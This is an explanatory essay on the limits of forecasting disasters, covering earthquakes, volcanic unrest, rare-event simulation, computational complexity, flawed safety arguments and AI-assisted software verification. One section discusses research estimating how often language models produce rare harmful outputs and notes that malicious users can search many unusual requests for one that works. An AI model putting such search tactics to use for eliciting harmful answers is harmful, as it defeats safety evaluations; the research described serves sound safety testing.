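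A laboratory fault goes through hundreds of nearly identical cycles with a microphone centimeters away. A large natural fault may slip once in several centuries, and seismometers have existed for little more than a century. The closest natural equivalent occurred in 2018 at Kīlauea in Hawaii, where the summit collapsed in about 60 steps, almost one a day, each with an earthquake of about magnitude 5. In 2025 Christopher Johnson, Kun Wang and Paul Johnson applied a speech-recognition network to the seismic recordings. It estimated very accurately how far the ground had moved at the time of the recording. When they used it to predict movement in the near future, they found hints of skill, but the results were not robust. This is discouraging because few natural faults will ever provide so many cycles.

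A University of Texas team's program had seemed to do better in a 30-week trial in China. Its weekly forecasts correctly anticipated 14 earthquakes to within about 300 kilometers, with one miss and eight false alarms. But moderate earthquakes are common in parts of China, and a circle 600 kilometers across often contains one, so a useful program would have to beat a forecast based on past rates and aftershocks. Sam Stockman, Daniel Lawson and Maximilian Werner made that comparison for California in *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), and none of the five neural networks they tested beat the standard statistical model.

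More computing would help little while the stress on the fault remains unknown. Sensors might help more, but a magnitude 8 earthquake can break 10,000 square kilometers of fault. Placing one in every 100-meter square would take a million sensors, many of them deeper than the deepest hole ever drilled, which reaches 12 kilometers. A superintelligence might surprise seismologists with a better theory, perhaps one that shows which few measurements matter. Until then, it could improve the systems that detect an earthquake's first waves and warn people seconds before the strong shaking arrives.

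### How much warning volcanoes give

Volcanoes are easier to forecast because magma has to break or push aside rock on its way up. This causes small earthquakes, lifts the ground and releases gas. The length of this unrest varies enormously, and some unrest ends without an eruption:

| Volcano | Unrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo, Philippines, 1991 | About ten weeks | Huge eruption; evacuation saved thousands of lives |
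| Mount St. Helens, US, 1980 | Two months | Large eruption |
| Chaitén, Chile, 2008 | Little more than a day | Large eruption |
| Ontake, Japan, 2014 | Small earthquakes two weeks earlier, then 11 minutes of tremor | Steam explosion that killed about 60 hikers |
| La Soufrière, Guadeloupe, 1976 | Several months | More than 70,000 people evacuated; steam explosions but no magma eruption |
| Campi Flegrei, Italy, 1982–84 | Two years | About 40,000 people moved; no eruption |

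At Rabaul in Papua New Guinea, thousands of earthquakes between 1983 and 1985 led officials to prepare for an eruption that did not come. In 1994 the volcano erupted after only 27 hours of strong earthquakes. Many residents left in time, partly because they had practiced during the earlier crisis.

The short warning at Chaitén may have been partly unavoidable. Jonathan Castro and Donald Dingwell estimated in 2009 that its magma rose from more than five kilometers down to near the surface in about four hours. Instruments close to the volcano might have detected deeper movements sooner, but the nearest seismometer was about 200 kilometers away.

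Even excellent monitoring does not give the date of an eruption. At Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano off Oregon, the seafloor rises as magma accumulates and sinks when the volcano erupts. William Chadwick and Scott Nooner used this pattern to forecast an eruption for 2015, which came that April. In late 2024 they forecast another before the end of 2025, because the seafloor had nearly returned to its earlier height, but the year ended without one. The rock evidently did not break at quite the same pressure as before, and no instrument measures its strength directly.

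### What crystals record about very large eruptions

Nobody has observed the buildup to an eruption of hundreds of cubic kilometers of magma, so petrologists, who study how rocks form, reconstruct it from crystals. A crystal in magma grows in layers, like a tree. When new magma arrives, the next layer has a different composition, and the boundary is sharp at first. Atoms then slowly diffuse across it until the eruption cools the crystal. If the blurred zone has a width $x$ and the atoms diffuse at a rate $D$, the time between the arrival and the eruption is roughly

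$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{D}.$$

In 2012 Timothy Druitt and colleagues applied this method to the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini in Greece, which expelled 40 to 60 cubic kilometers of magma. The volcano had gone 18,000 years without an eruption of that size, but most of the crystals recorded events from the century before it erupted. Large amounts of magma arrived during that century, and different batches were still mixing in the final months before the eruption.

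In *The Year Leading to a Supereruption* (2016), Guilherme Gualda and Stephen Sutton found even shorter times for a much larger eruption in California about 760,000 years ago. They calculated that more than 70 percent of the outer layers of its quartz crystals had grown in the year before the eruption. But the result depends heavily on $D$. In 2020 Michael Jollands and colleagues found that titanium diffuses in quartz hundreds of times more slowly than the earlier value, which would lengthen calculated times of days to years.

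A buildup of years or decades would probably lift the ground enough for satellites to detect. But officials who saw the ground rise at Yellowstone would not know how often such a rise ends without an eruption. Crystals cannot provide that rate, because magma that arrived without causing an eruption is still underground. Seismic imaging helps somewhat. In 2022 Ross Maguire and colleagues used it to estimate that Yellowstone's shallow reservoir is only 16 to 20 percent liquid, and magma generally needs to be about half liquid before it can erupt.

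A superintelligence could gain a good deal from more sensors, since many dangerous volcanoes have few or none. It could also combine data from all volcanoes to learn which kinds of unrest usually stop. More computing would sharpen images of magma reservoirs, but a better theory of how rock breaks would be more useful, because the way rock breaks determines whether rising magma stops. For the largest eruptions, there would still be no recorded buildup to test the theory against.

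The table includes storms for comparison. The suspected limits for earthquakes and eruptions are much less certain than the present limits, because no one has measured underground conditions well enough to see what would still be unpredictable.

| Hazard | Present horizon | Suspected intrinsic horizon | Evidence for calling it intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midlatitude storm | About 10 days | About 15 days | Fairly strong: rapid error growth in physics-based simulations |
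| Well-tracked asteroid | Decades to centuries | Often centuries, until close encounters magnify the error too much | Strong for the error growth, but better tracking has repeatedly moved the practical limit |
| Undiscovered asteroid | None, or days | The same as for a tracked one | None: the limit is missing observations |
| Long-period comet | Weeks to about two years; over a decade for the largest | Unknown, probably at least decades | None: the limit is how far telescopes can see |
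| Shape of the Earth's orbit | About 60 million years | About 60 million years | Very strong: millimeter precision would not extend it |
| Large earthquake | Seconds after it starts; otherwise only probabilities | Unknown, perhaps no warning before it starts | Moderate: similar beginnings of large and small earthquakes, and no clear warning at Parkfield |
| Ordinary eruption | Minutes to months, with false alarms | Unknown | Weak: magma can rise within hours, but its earlier movements are poorly measured |
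| Very large eruption | Untested, perhaps years to decades | Unknown | None: nobody has observed a buildup |

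## Estimating the probability of very rare catastrophes

Officials can use the probability of an eruption or a deadly heat wave to decide how much to spend on preparing for it, even when nobody can forecast its date. For very rare events, the historical record is too short to estimate that probability well. If a certain kind of disaster has not happened in 200 years of records, its probability could still be 1.5 percent per year, because a disaster with that probability has about a 5 percent chance of not happening in 200 years. In general, $n$ years without a disaster rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only probabilities above about $3/n$ per year. Showing that a disaster is rarer than once in a million years would therefore require about three million years of records without one. Researchers instead use simulations to generate more years of data than the record contains.

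### The cost of plain simulation

If an event has probability $p$ in each simulated year, it occurs about $Np$ times in $N$ years, give or take $\sqrt{Np}$. The relative error of the estimate is then about $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{Np}$, so the number of years needed is

$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating a probability of one in a million per year with an error of 10 percent takes 100 million simulated years, in which the event happens about 100 times. A climate model that simulated ten years per day would need about 27,000 years. The simulated years don't depend on each other, so 10,000 copies of the model running in parallel could finish in less than three years.

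Faster hardware helps more here than with logic puzzles, because the computation required is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the event. A computer a million times faster could handle events a million times rarer. But importance sampling and splitting, two methods from the early days of computing, can reduce the computation by as much without new hardware.

### Importance sampling and splitting

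Suppose a region's reservoirs run dry if a 20-week season has no rain. Each week is dry with probability one half, independently of the others, so the probability of such a season is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Importance sampling simulates a much drier climate, in which each week is dry with probability 95 percent. About 36 percent of the simulated seasons have no rain. Each of these is $(0.95/0.5)^{20}$, or about 376,000, times as likely in the simulated climate as in the real one, so the method counts it as 1/376,000 of a season. It counts seasons with rain as zero. The average of these weights over all simulated seasons estimates the true probability, and 180 seasons are enough for an error of about 10 percent.

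The estimate can be too low if the event can also happen in a way the planner overlooked. Suppose the region also loses its water if all 20 weeks are wet, because the dam then breaks. This is exactly as likely as the drought, so the true probability of disaster is twice as high. But 20 wet weeks in a row practically never occur in the dry simulated climate, so the estimate would be half the true value, and the simulated seasons would not reveal the error.

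Splitting needs less knowledge of how the event comes about. Suppose a river floods a city if it rises six meters, and only a tenth of simulations reach the first meter, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on. The computer runs 5,400 simulations and keeps the tenth or so that reach the first meter. It copies these, with small random changes, until it has 5,400 again, and continues them to see which reach the second meter. After six rounds, it multiplies the fractions that succeeded in each round, which gives about one in a million. If the copies soon become independent of each other, 32,400 runs are enough for a 10 percent error. A flood with a probability of one in a trillion would take 12 rounds and about 130,000 runs, compared with $10^{14}$ for plain simulation.

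Splitting requires some measure of how close a simulation is to disaster. For a flood, the height of the river is an obvious one. Someone estimating the chance that a burglar guesses a 20-digit code has no such measure, because the lock rejects a guess with 19 correct digits just as it rejects any other wrong guess.

### Heat waves that occur once in a million years

In 2003 a heat wave in western Europe killed more than 70,000 people. Nothing similar had happened there for centuries, so records can't show how often to expect it. In *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (2017), Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet looked for such events in Plasim, a fairly simple climate model. They used a form of importance sampling that copies some simulations and deletes others.

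They started many simulations from different states of the atmosphere. Every eight days, the computer checked how warm Europe had been in each one. It deleted many of the cooler simulations and copied the warmer ones, in numbers that on average were proportional to

$$e^{k\int A\,dt},$$

where $A$ is the difference between Europe's temperature and its normal value, and $k$ sets how strongly the method favors heat. The computer also altered the air pressure in each copy by less than one part in 10,000, and chaos made the copies drift apart. At the end, the researchers used the same weights in reverse to recover the probabilities in the original model.

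Six of these experiments used about as much computing as 1,100 years of ordinary simulation. They gave return times, the average times between events, of up to one to ten million years, using less than a thousandth of the computing that ordinary simulation would need. In an ordinary run of 1,000 years, Europe was more than two degrees warmer than normal over 90 days only once. A single experiment with strong selection produced several hundred such heat waves. For heat waves that occur every 10 to 300 years, both methods gave similar return times, which is good evidence that the correction works.

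*Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) explains that the method still requires a careful choice of $k$, because a formula that gives the right value for very long averages fails for a single season. The resulting probabilities are also those of Plasim, which the researchers had set to a permanent July with no day-night cycle. Applying them to the real Europe requires trusting the model far outside the conditions in which anyone has checked it.

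Planners can also look for dangerous events without estimating their probability. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that lets a computer calculate how each starting value affects the result. By slightly changing the starting state, they turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which had moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm that hit the US East Coast as Sandy did in 2012, but with a lower central pressure. They did the same with four other hurricanes. Planners can use such a storm for an exercise, but they still would not know whether to expect one every century or every million years.

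### AI models and storms they have never seen

AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones. At that speed, simulating 100 million years would take about as much computing as simulating 1,000 to 10,000 years with a physics-based model. Forecasters already use some of this speed to produce more forecasts of each storm. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which can produce 1,000 possible 15-day forecasts, compared with 50 from conventional systems. If a storm has a 1 percent chance of turning toward a city, a set of 50 forecasts has about a 40 percent chance of including that turn, while a set of 1,000 almost certainly includes it.

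More forecasts don't help if the model cannot produce the event at all. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with the model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another without any data containing tropical cyclones of about Category 3 or stronger. Both versions then forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

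The restricted version failed to predict Hurricane Lee's very rapid strengthening in 2023. It forecast that Lee would first weaken and then become a moderate Category 3 storm, while almost all forecasts from the full version reached Category 5, though about a day late. Removing the strong storms had cut the restricted version's training data by a quarter, but a third version that lost a random quarter did about as well as the full one. The failure therefore came from the lack of strong storms, not the smaller amount of data. For ordinary weather, the restricted version was as accurate as the others, so routine checks would not have revealed the problem.

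FourCastNet could partly transfer what it had learned between regions. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from its training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still predicted some of that region's strongest storms. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines a similar case, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which the AI model GraphCast predicted well. A model may be able to predict an event that is new to one place because it has learned from similar events elsewhere, but it has no such examples for a storm stronger than any on Earth in the past 40 years.

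Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the same weakness without removing any data. They identified every place and time in 2018 and 2020 where heat, cold or wind broke the record in the training data, including more than 160,000 heat records in 2020 alone. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted these records better than the AI models did at nearly every lead time, although most of the AI models were better on average weather. The more an event exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their predictions were capped at a limit. The AI models also tended to err on the same events, so averaging their forecasts would remove only part of the error.

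Newer models do better with strong storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) used 178 tropical cyclones to test three AI models that each produce a range of forecasts. The two in operational use improved on ECMWF's set of forecasts by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide. This weakens the claim that AI models fail at extremes in general, but 178 recent storms are unlikely to include a once-in-10,000-years storm.

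The fast and the reliable models can also be used together. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI model with rare-event sampling in Plasim. An AI model can help select which simulations to copy, while the physics-based model calculates the weather. Poor selections make the search take longer, but the weights still correct for them as long as enough simulations reach the event.

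### Why exact probabilities are hard to compute

Simulation estimates probabilities, but complexity theorists have also studied how hard it is to calculate them exactly when the model is completely known. They usually study networks of events in which the probability of each event depends on a few others. For example, the probability of a blackout might depend on whether there is a storm and on the state of the power lines.

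In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that computing exact probabilities in networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. In the storm shelter puzzle, if officials tossed a coin for each of the four shelters, the probability of satisfying all five rules would be 7/16, because seven of the 16 combinations satisfy them. Calculating such a probability exactly is the same as counting solutions. Computational Complexity notes that a fast way to count them would solve every problem in NP and in a much larger family called the polynomial-time hierarchy.

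Tossing the coins 10,000 times gives an estimate of the share of combinations that satisfy the rules, accurate to within about one percentage point however large the puzzle is. That is too coarse for estimating a probability of one in a million, and even deciding whether the probability is above zero is NP-hard.

Estimation gets harder if the forecaster has observed something and wants to know what follows from it. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating such conditional probabilities is NP-hard, even if the estimate may be off by almost one half. A program that could estimate, with an error below 0.5, the probability that shelter A is open given that all the rules hold could also be used to find a solution. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has A open. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below one, so some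 solution has A closed. Fixing A accordingly and then doing the same for B, C and D in turn completes the solution. An analyst who asks how likely an attack is, given particular warning signs, faces a question of this kind.

Dagum and Luby also found in 1997 that an algorithm can make good estimates in polynomial time if none of the network's probabilities is close to 0 or 1 and there are only a few observations. Models of catastrophes often break the first condition because they include unlikely events, such as every backup pump at a reactor failing.

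SAT solvers can also produce estimates, using an idea Larry Stockmeyer published in 1983. The program adds random rules to the puzzle, each of which eliminates about half of all settings, and the solver checks whether any solution remains. If the solutions tend to disappear after about 30 rules, there were originally roughly $2^{30}$, or a billion, solutions. This works even when solutions are extremely rare, as long as the solver can handle the extra rules.

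### The permanent

Suppose 20 rescue teams lose contact during an earthquake, and each goes to one of 20 collapsed buildings at random. Let $a_{ij}$ be the probability that team $i$ goes to building $j$. The probability that every building gets exactly one team is the permanent of this table of numbers,

$$\mathrm{PERM}(A) = \sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)},$$

where the sum runs over every way $\sigma$ of assigning the $n$ teams to different buildings. If all buildings are equally likely, the answer is $20!/20^{20}$, or about one in 43 million. For general probabilities the sum has $20!$ terms, more than two billion billion. The determinant, a standard quantity in algebra, has the same terms but gives half of them a minus sign, and a computer can calculate it quickly because many terms cancel. Valiant proved that computing the permanent is #P-hard, even if every entry is 0 or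 1.

In November 2026 AI models proved a limit on one way of computing it. VP is the class of polynomials that circuits of moderate size can compute using only additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Anthropic released its model's proof that VP ≠ VNP on November 23, and OpenAI released another later the same day, as Aaronson reports. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an $n \times n$ table needs at least about

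$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

operations for some constant $c$. With $c = 1$ and logarithms to base 2, this is only about three million operations for a table with 1,000 rows, while the best known method takes about $2^{1000}$. The bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$, but the true cost may be far higher.

The result does not settle whether P equals NP. An ordinary program can do more than add and multiply. For instance, its next step can depend on individual digits, so it might compute the permanent in a way the theorem does not cover. Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity that the proof doesn't supply a technique for the full power of ordinary computation.

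Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2001 that a randomized method can approximate the permanent of a table with no negative entries in polynomial time, to any desired relative error. The method starts from a table whose entries are all 1, which has a permanent of $n!$, and gradually changes it into the given table. At each stage it moves randomly among possible assignments to estimate the ratio between the new permanent and the old one. Multiplying $n!$ by all the ratios gives the final estimate, much as in splitting.

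This guarantee is much stronger than the fixed approximation ratios for problems such as Max-Cut. The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest, because even an improved version takes about $n^7$ steps. If some entries are negative, large terms can cancel, and even deciding whether the permanent is positive is #P-hard. A forecaster avoids that difficulty because probabilities are never negative. In the rescue example, the proof that no small circuit computes the exact permanent would hardly matter, since nobody knows the teams' probabilities to more than a digit or two.

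### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A tiny calculated probability may be far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a simple formula. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, $r$ the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and $s$ its probability if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then

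$$(1-f)\,r + f\,s.$$

A safety report provides only $r$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

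A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives can depend on getting them right. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

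Particle colliders provide the most extreme numbers. Before a collider on Long Island started running in 2000, physicists calculated that it had a chance below two in a billion per year of producing a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. They relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying planets or stars. Five years later, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on surviving planets could study the question. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already run for five years with a flawed argument for its safety.

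*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$. Even if the chance of a flaw in the physicist's reasoning were only one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the chance of disaster from this source would be $10^{-18}$, which is $10^{22}$ times higher than the physicist's limit.

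The least reliable part of the formula is $s$, the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument, which is usually a guess. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that it is the hardest term to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely, and most flawed arguments still reach the right conclusion. If $s$ were only one in a billion, the correction in the first example would disappear. The formula is therefore better for showing that a calculated risk of $10^{-40}$ can't be taken at face value than for estimating the actual risk.

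### How much a better reasoner could help

Ord and colleagues divide flaws in a risk estimate into mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. A superintelligence could almost eliminate calculation mistakes, since AI systems already write proofs that a computer can check line by line. It could also reduce mistakes in the model. The physicists behind the Castle Bravo test understood nuclear reactions in general but overlooked one that a more careful reasoner might well have thought of.

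Mistakes in the theory are harder to avoid. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat out of the Earth to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. A superintelligence with Kelvin's data might have suspected an unknown source of heat, but it would have needed an experiment to find out.

Several independent arguments are safer than one. The main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments: any black holes would evaporate, those that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed certain stars that still exist. If each argument had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But a 0.1 percent chance of an error common to all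 three would raise that to about one in a thousand. A thousand copies of one AI that check each other's work have the same problem, because they may all overlook the same thing.

It would also be hard to find out how reliable the superintelligence is. If it made 1,000 checkable predictions and all were right, the $3/n$ rule would imply only that its error rate on such questions was probably below 0.3 percent. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk model on smaller and more common disasters of the same type. This works well for floods but not for a planet turning into strange matter, because that disaster has no smaller version to test on.

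### Rare outputs of AI models

The machine's own rare failures add to the chance that its advice is wrong. They also matter because a widely used model answers many requests. If each request has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous answer and the model receives a billion requests a day, there is about a 63 percent chance of at least one dangerous answer on any given day.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compared ways to estimate how often a small language model would produce a very rare output. The outputs were particular words or symbols that the models almost never chose next, used as harmless stand-ins for dangerous behavior. Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects the estimate for having favored them. Two others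 recorded the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to values extreme enough to cause the output. These two might detect a danger even if nobody can find an input that triggers it.

Importance sampling performed best, with its top method scoring about 2.2 for one model and 3.2 for another (lower is better). The best extrapolation method scored about 3.8 and 4.9, and always guessing the same probability scored about 6.5 and 6.9.

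Importance sampling and extrapolation both have trouble with the rarest outputs. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no input that triggers them, so its estimate drops to zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because it treats internal values as independent when they are not. The paper applies the idea behind splitting and estimates the probability as a product over increasingly extreme levels of a score.

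In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to forecast how a model would behave after release by testing it on far fewer requests than it would then receive. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond harmfully, such as by helping to make a dangerous chemical. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they added requests. By extending this trend, they could predict the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

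Such a forecast assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test. A malicious user can try thousands of unusual requests and keep the one that works, so a low probability among ordinary requests offers little protection against them.

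## Software and cryptography: finding one flaw and ruling out all flaws

An attacker who targets ordinary software, like a malicious user of an AI model, needs only one input that works. Suppose a program reads messages of 100 bytes. An attacker can prove it has a flaw by producing one message that crashes it, and anyone can check the claim by sending that message. A defender who wants to rule out such flaws has to show that none of the $256^{100}$ possible messages, or nearly $10^{241}$, crashes the program. Testing a billion messages per second for a century would cover about $3 \times 10^{18}$ of them.

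### Some attack, every attack

If a computer can quickly check whether a proposed attack on a program works, the problem of deciding whether an attack exists belongs to NP. Deciding whether the program is safe from every attack belongs to coNP, which means that whenever the answer is no, there is a short, easily checked proof, in this case a working attack.

A safe program may have no short proof of its safety. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then under any rules of proof, some safe programs have only enormously long proofs of safety. Haken's theorem about patients and beds shows this for one simple kind of proof. Nobody has proved it for all kinds, and doing so would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

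Choosing a defense is probably harder still. The defender wants to know whether some defense $d$ stops every attack $a$, and the order of "some" and "every" matters:

| Claim | In symbols | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Some attack works | $\exists a$ | NP |
| No attack works | $\forall a$ | coNP |
| Some defense stops every attack | $\exists d\,\forall a$ | $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Every attack has a defense that stops it | $\forall a\,\exists d$ | $\Pi_2^p$ |

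If a museum has two doors and one guard, the guard can stop a burglar at either door by standing there, so every attack has a defense, but no single position covers both doors. A defender who can see the attack coming and react in time needs only the weaker claim in the last row, that every attack has some defense. This is one reason fast detection is valuable.

The last two classes form the second level of the polynomial-time hierarchy, and each further exchange of moves between attacker and defender adds a level. If P = NP, the hierarchy collapses and all four questions become easy. Otherwise, there seems to be no quick way to check a proposed defense, because checking it means ruling out every attack. With 30 yes-or-no choices on each side, exhaustive search needs up to about a billion tests to check one defense and about $10^{18}$ to check them all.

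Engineers often avoid most of this work with a loop. A program proposes a defense, and a solver looks for an attack that beats it. The program adds that attack to a list and proposes a new defense that stops everything on the list. If the solver shows that no attack remains, the latest defense works. The loop may end after a few dozen rounds because one change often stops many attacks. But if the solver fails to find an attack, without searching exhaustively or proving that none exists, the defender has learned much less.

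### Rice's theorem

These classes describe attacks of limited length on programs that finish quickly. Without such limits, safety is undecidable. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain password. If one could, we could use it to tell whether any program P eventually stops. We would write a program Q that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the password, and check whether Q ever prints it. Q prints the password exactly when P stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether P stops for every P.

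The proof works for other properties too. If a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, Q should run P and then imitate a program that has it. If the idle program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". Programmers can then rewrite whatever the checker fails to approve. The compiler for the programming language Rust takes roughly this approach, accepting only programs that follow strict rules about which parts may use which piece of memory. The rules prevent most memory errors, except in sections that the programmer marks as unsafe, but they also reject some harmless programs. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of the vulnerabilities in Android to 24 percent in five years,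 as its programmers wrote more new code in languages like Rust.

Programmers can also write a program and its proof together. In a comment on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that engineers who design their own systems for verification don't need to verify arbitrary software. This is his answer to the undecidability of halting, which people often cite as an objection to verification. The answer is convincing for new software, but most software in use today was written without a proof in mind.

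### More flaws than people can fix

Software companies and researchers give each publicly reported vulnerability an identifier called a CVE. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 93,450 CVEs for 2026 up to November 9, roughly twice the total for all of 2025. Only 442 of them credit Anthropic, and VulnCheck knows of attackers using two of those.

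Anthropic has found far more flaws than those CVEs cover. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its strongest models to look for vulnerabilities. By November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed. Maintainers of the affected projects had received 5,087 reports and released fixes for 629.

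Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's lower count of 217 flaws fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to VulnCheck counting only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even by the higher count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

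Some reports of flaws don't require a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Checking reports takes maintainers' time, and Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step in its own process. A superintelligence could check reports and write fixes much faster, but attackers could still use a flaw until maintainers accepted the fix and users installed it.

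A long list of flaws also doesn't tell anyone how many remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one search finds $n_1$ flaws, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are in both, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one search finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 400. The searches found 160 different flaws between them, so about 240 would remain. If they had 78 in common, the estimated total would be about 103, and practically none would remain. But the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Two copies of the same AI would probably find mostly the same flaws and miss the same ones, so the estimated number remaining could be close to zero when there are still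 many.

Finding a flaw requires a way to recognize it. A crash is obvious, but a banking website may run without crashing while letting a customer transfer a negative amount, which takes money from the recipient. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break rules that are only implicit in the software, so automated tools rarely detect them. The team tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. A model can often guess the unwritten rule that a program breaks, but the rule must be written down before anyone can prove that the program follows it.

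### What a proof about software covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking every step. A short proof can cover an astronomical number of inputs. Suppose a program copies a message byte by byte into a storage area with 100 places, and a counter $i$ records how many bytes it has copied. The program copies another byte only if $i$ is below 100, then adds 1 to $i$. The counter starts at 0, and if it is at most 100 before a step, it is at most 100 afterward, because the program adds 1 only when $i$ is below 100. So the program never writes outside the storage area, however long the message is.

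Real programs need many such arguments. One example is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the rest. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Few projects could devote that much work to a proof.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs to see if it crashes, and turned each test into a statement about all inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации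 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, and about 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

The proofs cover 239 test programs and every input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are more than $10^{150,000,000}$ such inputs. For each one, the test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs don't cover functions that the test never calls, or programs that use the library differently. A library could also pass while giving wrong answers. The seL4 proof is stronger in this respect because it shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude proved something similar for one Linux kernel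 component, which unpacks compressed data according to a public standard.

Every such proof also depends on a mathematical model of the computer. Claude's proofs use a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, while most servers and many laptops use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Claude's proofs, it is about the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

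A security proof can still miss a flaw if the model it relies on leaves out something that matters. In 2018 researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak secrets through the timing of work they do in advance, even while running a correct program. Proofs based on a processor's official description had not ruled this out, because those descriptions don't cover timing.

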